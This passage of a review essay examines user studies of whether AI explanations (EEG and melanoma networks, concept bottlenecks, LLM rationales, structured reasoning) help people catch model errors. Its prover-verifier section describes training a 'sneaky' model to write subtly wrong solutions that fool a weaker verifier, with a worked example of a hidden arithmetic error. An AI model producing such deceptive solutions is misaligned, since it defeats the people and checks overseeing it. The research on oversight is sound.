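Results are better in medicine. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network that sorts EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) into seizures, four kinds of seizure-like pattern, and everything else. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Half had the network's help only in the first round, and half only in the second.

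The participants' average accuracy was 47% without the network's help and 71% with it, and all of them improved. They also took longer over each recording with help, about 32 seconds instead of 25, so they were probably not just copying the answer. Five other invited people did not finish both rounds, and the study used recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the network might help less on a typical hospital ward.

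The bigger problem is that the screen showed two aids beside each recording: a similar recording stored in the network and a bar chart of the probability the network assigned to each category. The bar chart alone could account for the whole 24-point improvement. Barnett and colleagues present the result as evidence for an interpretable system, and it does show that the system as a whole helped. But they would have needed a third condition, in which people saw only the bar chart, to measure what the matched recording contributed.

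Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, included that condition. Their network detects named features of a skin lesion, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features on its melanoma list. This works much like a concept bottleneck with a very simple last step. The explanation lists the features and outlines their locations, but the outlines come from Grad-CAM and are therefore post-hoc.

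The study had three phases. Clinicians first diagnosed images alone, then with the network's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles:

| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the network | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
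| Agreement when the network was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis raised accuracy by 6.1 points, and the explanation added another 0.9, which was not statistically significant. The explanation always came last, so even that gain may partly reflect practice. If Chanda and colleagues had compared only the first and last phases, as the EEG study did, they would have found a 7-point improvement and might have credited it to the explanations.

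The agreement figures help explain why the effect was so small. The network had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test set. If it was right about as often in the study, clinicians accepted roughly 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. In every 100 images, explanations would then lead them to accept between one and two more correct diagnoses and about one more wrong one, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out. The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't prove that explanations increased overreliance, but it gives no sign that they reduced it.

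Either way, the clinicians' accuracy remained below the network's test score, because they rejected more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments would have done better on average by adopting the model's price than by adjusting it. An explanation could therefore help a lot just by persuading people to accept more correct predictions, provided it didn't also persuade them to accept wrong ones.

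*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study from 2025, reports a better result for this kind of explanation. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 points higher with explanations than with an ordinary AI system. This time the difference was statistically significant, though it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The two studies don't really conflict, because the uncertainty in the first was large enough to allow a gain of almost 3 points. Together they suggest that explanations with named skin features have a small benefit at best.

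The benefit may also depend on the reader's expertise. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification tended to gain slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who said they rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Readers need to be able to recognise black dots near the edge of a lesion to tell whether the network is right about them. This would also help explain why people who knew little about birds did so badly with prototypes.

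### Liking an explanation and using it

Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the network's by about 18%, although their accuracy hardly changed. Chanda and colleagues consider this a step towards getting such systems into clinics. However, the clinicians were already accepting 63% of the network's wrong diagnoses, and more trust will not help them find those errors. Higher trust would be good news if they had instead been distrusting a reliable system for no reason.

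Other studies have found similar gaps between opinion and performance. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the small transparent model than in the large opaque one, but they followed both equally closely. Participants in the bird studies rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task, then lowered it to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done. Although the explanations had not helped them much to find mistakes, they said they would choose a network without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

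Many evaluations measure only people's opinions of the explanations. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) describe a method that rebuilds an image network's internal representation from a set of named concepts and predicts from the rebuilt version. They asked 39 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the concepts are visible features, faithfully describe the image, and have a causal relationship with the prediction. Its concepts scored higher than those written by a language model that had not seen the images.

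The volunteers could judge the first two statements by looking at the picture. They couldn't tell whether a concept had caused the network's prediction, so their ratings of the third statement measured only how plausible the concept sounded as a reason. These ratings also may not match whether the prediction is correct. In one of the paper's examples, the network correctly identified a Tibetan terrier in a photograph, but one of the main concepts behind the prediction was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". A volunteer would presumably give this a low rating, and someone who relied on it to check the network might reject a correct answer. Gong and colleagues didn't test how often people would make such mistakes.

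In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) argues that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough, and cites a review of 381 explainable AI papers, only 5% of which focused explicitly on evaluating the methods in depth. He also reports that even a modest study takes a lot of work. A pilot showed that participants could judge the explanations only if the animals were familiar, such as zebras and elephants. The methods' visual outputs also looked so different that they confused people, so a student had to redraw them all in one style.

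In the final survey, 148 people picked the best explanations for each photograph without knowing which method had produced them. ProtoPNet scored 1,045 points, and two post-hoc methods scored 763 and 643. People with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without it preferred one of the post-hoc methods. The survey measured preference, so it doesn't contradict ProtoPNet's poor results in the bird studies. Redrawing the explanations also seems to have turned ProtoPNet's into highlighted regions of the photograph. If so, people weren't judging the matched pictures that make the network distinctive.

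### Corrections, physical laws and causal graphs

With a concept bottleneck, people can also correct a concept instead of only accepting or rejecting the prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections without any mistakes, but people would make some. In their best bird network, 3.1% of the 112 concept scores were wrong, or about 3.5 per photograph. Suppose a birdwatcher reviews all 112, fixes every wrong one and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. The photograph would then have about 5.4 wrong concepts on average, up from 3.5.

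Showing the birdwatcher only a few doubtful scores would be more sensible, but the choice of scores would matter, and Verghese and colleagues identified a further risk: fixing one of two errors can make the prediction worse. A user study would need to record the scores that people wrongly change as well as those they fix, and compare the final accuracy with that of people who see only the prediction. The melanoma studies come closest to this, but their clinicians could only read the list of features and then make their own diagnosis.

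These experiments also provide no evidence about networks constrained by physical laws or causal graphs. A fair test of a causal graph would include some reversed arrows and ask doctors to choose a treatment as well as predict the network's output. Part of the benefit of a physical law would not appear in any of the measures above. If a network cannot violate the conservation of energy, people don't have to check for violations and can spend their time on other errors.

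An experiment could test whether a physical constraint also helps people find those other errors. Some engineers could see only the two corrected energy flows from the earlier example, while others also see the raw values. The experiment would need to include wrong predictions whose raw values have the right total. Engineers who had learned to look at the size of the correction might accept more of these predictions than engineers who had never seen it.

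## Do explanation modules help people check predictions?

Written explanations can help people answer questions and predict what a model will do, but few experiments have tested whether they help people catch a model's mistakes. The clearest progress came from training a language model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. People judged these solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only to get the right answer, but the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems.

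### Selected parts of an X-ray

Jethani and colleagues, who had found that a selector can encode the answer in its choice of pixels, also showed two radiologists the pixels selected from chest X-rays. The networks predicted whether the heart was enlarged. Doctors can judge this by comparing the widest part of the heart with the width of the chest, so a good selection should include the edges of both.

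The radiologists ranked the four designs' selections for each of 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks, had an average rank of 1.08, so it came first almost every time. The jointly trained designs did worse, with averages of 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. They also did poorly on the automatic test. They were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors, but EVAL-X, the independent evaluator, was only 52% to 54% accurate when it used their selections. That is little better than guessing, since about half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

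The radiologists compared explanations and did not judge whether any prediction was right. Roughly a quarter of the predictions were wrong, and a selection showing the edges of the heart would look equally sensible whether the prediction was right or wrong. It might not save a radiologist much work either, since she has to look at those edges anyway.

### Sketches shown for a fraction of a second

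Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, built a module that draws its explanations. Their network recognises facial expressions through a concept bottleneck, with muscle movements such as a raised inner eyebrow as the concepts. The module then picks out lines in the parts of the photograph that mattered for those concepts and turns them into a sketch of 24 strokes. It adjusts the strokes to minimise

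$$-\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa\, \kappa$$

Here $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are lists of numbers that represent the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The sketch should therefore resemble the photograph, suggest the predicted label and have smooth lines.

The label term could mislead anyone using the sketch to check the prediction. If the network mistakes a sad face for an angry one, this term makes the drawing look angrier. The effect may be small, because $\lambda_t$ is only 0.1 and the module switches the term off for the last 30% of the drawing process.

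In the main experiment, 176 people each saw 72 images, most for less than a fifth of a second, and named the expression. The images were photographs, sketches, outline drawings or heat maps. When an image appeared for 33 milliseconds, people's answers matched the network's prediction more often with the module's sketches or simple outlines than with the photographs. With more time, the photographs worked best. Heat maps shown without the photograph were the least helpful.

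But the score measures agreement with the network, which was 82% accurate. If the network calls a sad face angry, the score falls when someone correctly sees sadness and rises when a sketch hides the mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people could find the network's errors.

They also asked ten people without medical training to talk through pictures of skin lesions with different overlays. Some said the sketches helped them judge features such as an irregular border, and one said the lines took time to understand. The paper concludes that sketches better support diagnosis by lay people, but this study recorded the participants' comments, not how many lesions they diagnosed correctly.

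### Do written reasons help people answer?

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people answered a question, read an explanation written by a language model, and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the team used the majority answer.

| | General-knowledge questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 17.8% | 15.3% |
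| Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after | 35.0% | 54.9% |

The team calls explanations in the first row useful and those in the last row not useful. However, the last row combines questions that people got wrong both times with questions that they got right before seeing the explanation and wrong afterward. Suppose the second group makes up $m$ percent of all the general-knowledge questions. People's accuracy was then $47.2 + m$ percent before the explanations and 65.0 percent after them, a change of $17.8 - m$ points. If $m$ is 5, accuracy rose by 12.8 points, but if $m$ is 20, it fell by 2.2 points. We can't work out $m$ from the three percentages in the table, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped overall.

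The three models in the study got only 57% to 67% of the general-knowledge questions right, so many explanations supported a wrong answer. But whether the model was right had almost no statistical relationship with whether its explanation was useful. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. Both dates are wrong, but people evidently didn't check them, and the explanation led them to change their answer to "yes", which is correct.

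Joshi and colleagues then trained a model to write explanations that would also help with similar questions. The share of useful explanations rose by only 2%, and the share of misleading ones fell by only 4%. These models date from the time of GPT-3. Newer ones make fewer factual errors, but better writing can also make a false explanation harder to spot. Si and co-authors reported in 2024 that explanations from language models helped people judge factual claims, except when the explanations were wrong but convincing.

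### Predicting a model's other answers

An explanation can also help someone predict how a model will answer related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there.

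The team generated follow-up questions for each explanation and had people work out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. It then calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{follow-up questions where the model gave the implied answer}}{\text{follow-up questions with an implied answer}}$$

For yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The explanations implied an answer to only 53% to 59% of the follow-up questions. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

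To check the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is worse than guessing, so someone who believed these explanations would have been wrong about the model more often than right.

That experiment had no comparison group without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people's predictions with and without them. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and later with it. The test used 50 questions with seven follow-ups each, and people predicted more accurately with the explanations.

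Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models acting as judges, using explanations from three models. When the model had written its reasoning before answering, the explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 14.9. The stronger judge had less to gain because it already predicted better without explanations. Justifications written after the answer, which could not have affected it, were just as useful for predicting the next one, with gains of 31.5 and 15.6 points.

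Predicting a model's answers is different from knowing when they are wrong. Someone might learn to predict GPT-4's answer about pork belly without knowing whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca.

### Looking for mistakes in worked solutions

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested more directly whether people notice mistakes. He had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, split its solutions to grade-school maths problems into steps. Each step had a goal, assumptions and a partial result, and included everything a reader needed to check it. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on, or point out a mistake and have the model redo the solution from there.

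Eighty people each judged four solutions, two right and two wrong. Thirty-seven saw the structured steps, and 43 saw the model's ordinary reasoning.

| | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
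| Wrong solutions fixed, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People rated the structured steps as significantly easier to use and more useful, but they did no better with them. Their lower scores for judging and fixing solutions could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the structure hurt their performance. But almost two-thirds of the people who used the structured steps missed both wrong solutions, and guessing would have gotten half of the judgments right.

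Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits. The structured solutions repeated the context at each step, which made them about three times as long as the ordinary ones (roughly 1,090 tokens compared with 345). People might check solutions even less carefully in normal use, because the model gets about 96% of these problems right and they would see a wrong solution only once in 24 problems.

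### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Schröppel used the model's instructions to change the format of its solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues also used grade-school maths, but changed the model itself (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They first rewarded a model only for correct answers, which showed why such a change might be necessary. The model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

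Their alternative trains a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

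A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes part of its training data in the next. If $h(x)$ is the helpful solution to problem $x$, and $v$ is 1 when the verifier accepts a solution and 0 when it rejects it, the ideal result is

$$h(x) \text{ is right and } v(x, h(x)) = 1 \text{ for every } x, \qquad v(x, z) = 0 \text{ for every wrong solution } z$$

Real models only approximate this. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

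The wrong solutions became subtler over time. An early one discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses were left. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution correctly set up the division of 1,150 by 400 but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three and owed $100 each instead of $75.

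To test whether people benefited, the team gave 75 raters 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. As training progressed, the raters judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as when the team rewarded correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% with this training and 80% with rewards for correct answers alone.

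That is a high price. Suppose raters misjudge 40% of the solutions from the more accurate model and 20% of those from the more checkable one, whether the solutions are right or wrong. (These rates are invented, but one is double the other, in line with OpenAI's figure.) Out of 100 solutions, they would accept:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 60% of 80 = 48 | 40% of 20 = 8 |
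| More checkable model | 80% of 60 = 48 | 20% of 40 = 8 |

The result is exactly the same for both models. If the error rates were 20% and 10% instead, raters would accept four wrong solutions from either model, but 64 correct ones from the more accurate model and only 54 from the more checkable one. Solutions that are easier to check would still save time, but raters would not end up with better answers.

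The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot with ten raters, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions from later rounds, possibly because the flaws were harder to see. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed, and their main experiment tested only the helpful model's own mistakes.

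Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One is trained only to get the right answer, and the other, the translator, rewrites that solution in a form that a verifier can check. Training rewards the translator for convincing the verifier when the answer is right and penalizes it for doing so when the answer is wrong. With small models, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. Translation made the solutions shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them better.

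The translator writes its explanation after the answer is fixed, as in a predict-then-explain network, so the text may not describe how the first model found the answer. This may not matter for a maths problem. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explaining a model's reasoning from letting someone verify its answer, and a valid derivation is enough to verify an answer however the model found it. There is no such derivation for a prediction that a pneumonia patient will survive. A doctor who wants to know whether the prediction relies on the misleading asthma pattern needs an explanation of how the network reached it.

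### When is checking easier than solving?

In 2023, Vasconcelos and co-authors, and separately Fok and Weld, proposed a reason for mixed results like these. They argued that an explanation helps people catch mistakes when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos and co-authors used mazes, where tracing a drawn route is much quicker than finding one.

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Suppose that a prediction is wrong with probability $p$, and that accepting a wrong one costs $L$. Solving the task takes effort $s$. Checking the explanation takes effort $k$ and catches a share $d$ of the mistakes, after which the person has to solve the task. If people never reject a right prediction, checking is the best choice when

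$$k + p\,d\,s + p\,(1-d)\,L < \min(s,\ pL)$$

For example, suppose 20% of predictions are wrong, a missed mistake wastes 100 minutes, solving the task takes 15 minutes, and checking catches 80% of mistakes. Accepting every prediction wastes 20 minutes on average, and solving every task takes 15. Checking a prediction takes $k$ minutes, plus an average of 2.4 minutes to solve the tasks where it catches a mistake and 4 minutes lost to missed mistakes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if $k$ is less than 8.6. Someone given an explanation that takes 12 minutes to check would do better to ignore it and solve the task.

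The training experiment by Kirchner and colleagues is the best evidence for this account. People took longer and made more errors when solutions became harder to read, and they were faster and more accurate when solutions became clearer. Schröppel's result also fits, since solving a grade-school problem may take less effort than reading a thousand tokens about it. But he did not measure effort, so the account may only seem to fit in hindsight. Explanations could save almost no effort with facial expressions, because people could recognise many of them from a photograph in a fraction of a second.

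The general-knowledge questions fit this account less well. Checking the explanation about Al Capone requires knowing when the Harlem Renaissance took place, and someone who knew that could probably have answered the question without help. On this account, such explanations won't help people catch mistakes, which may well be true. Yet people corrected their answers to almost 18% of the questions, presumably because they often believed the explanations without checking them.

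Making a prediction quick to check is also not enough, because people have to realise what needs checking. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the coefficients could have checked in seconds how much the model added for an extra bathroom, but they were no better at correcting the inflated prices than people who didn't see them.

People also make mistakes while checking. Mathematical theories of interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, assume that the verifier performs every check perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge a check even when told exactly what to do. If someone judges each step correctly 95% of the time, they will wrongly object to at least one step in about 40% of correct ten-step solutions, because $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Splitting a solution into more steps makes each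 one simpler but adds chances for this error.

### Comparing modules with structural constraints

Neither these experiments nor the studies of additive models, prototypes or named skin features compared an explanation module with a structural constraint using the same people and the same task. The bird study came close by comparing prototype networks with heat maps, but the heat maps were post-hoc.

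Comparing results across studies can't show whether written reasoning is easier to check than prototypes, because the tasks differ in difficulty. People who read the language model's ordinary reasoning judged 68% of maths solutions correctly, compared with about 60% of predictions for people who saw ProtoPNet's matched pictures in the bird study. But most adults can solve a grade-school maths problem without any explanation, while few can tell 200 species of bird apart.

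SketchXplain would be a convenient starting point for a fair comparison of explanations because it produces both a list of named concepts and a sketch for each photograph. Zhang and colleagues expect sketches to be more intuitive than terms such as "lip corner depressor", but leave the comparison to future work. An experiment could show some people the concepts, others the sketch and others only the prediction, then count how many wrong predictions each group rejects. The network's accuracy would be the same for every group, so any difference would come from what people saw. The experiment would need a harder task than recognising a smile, since people who can do the task at a glance have little use for either explanation.
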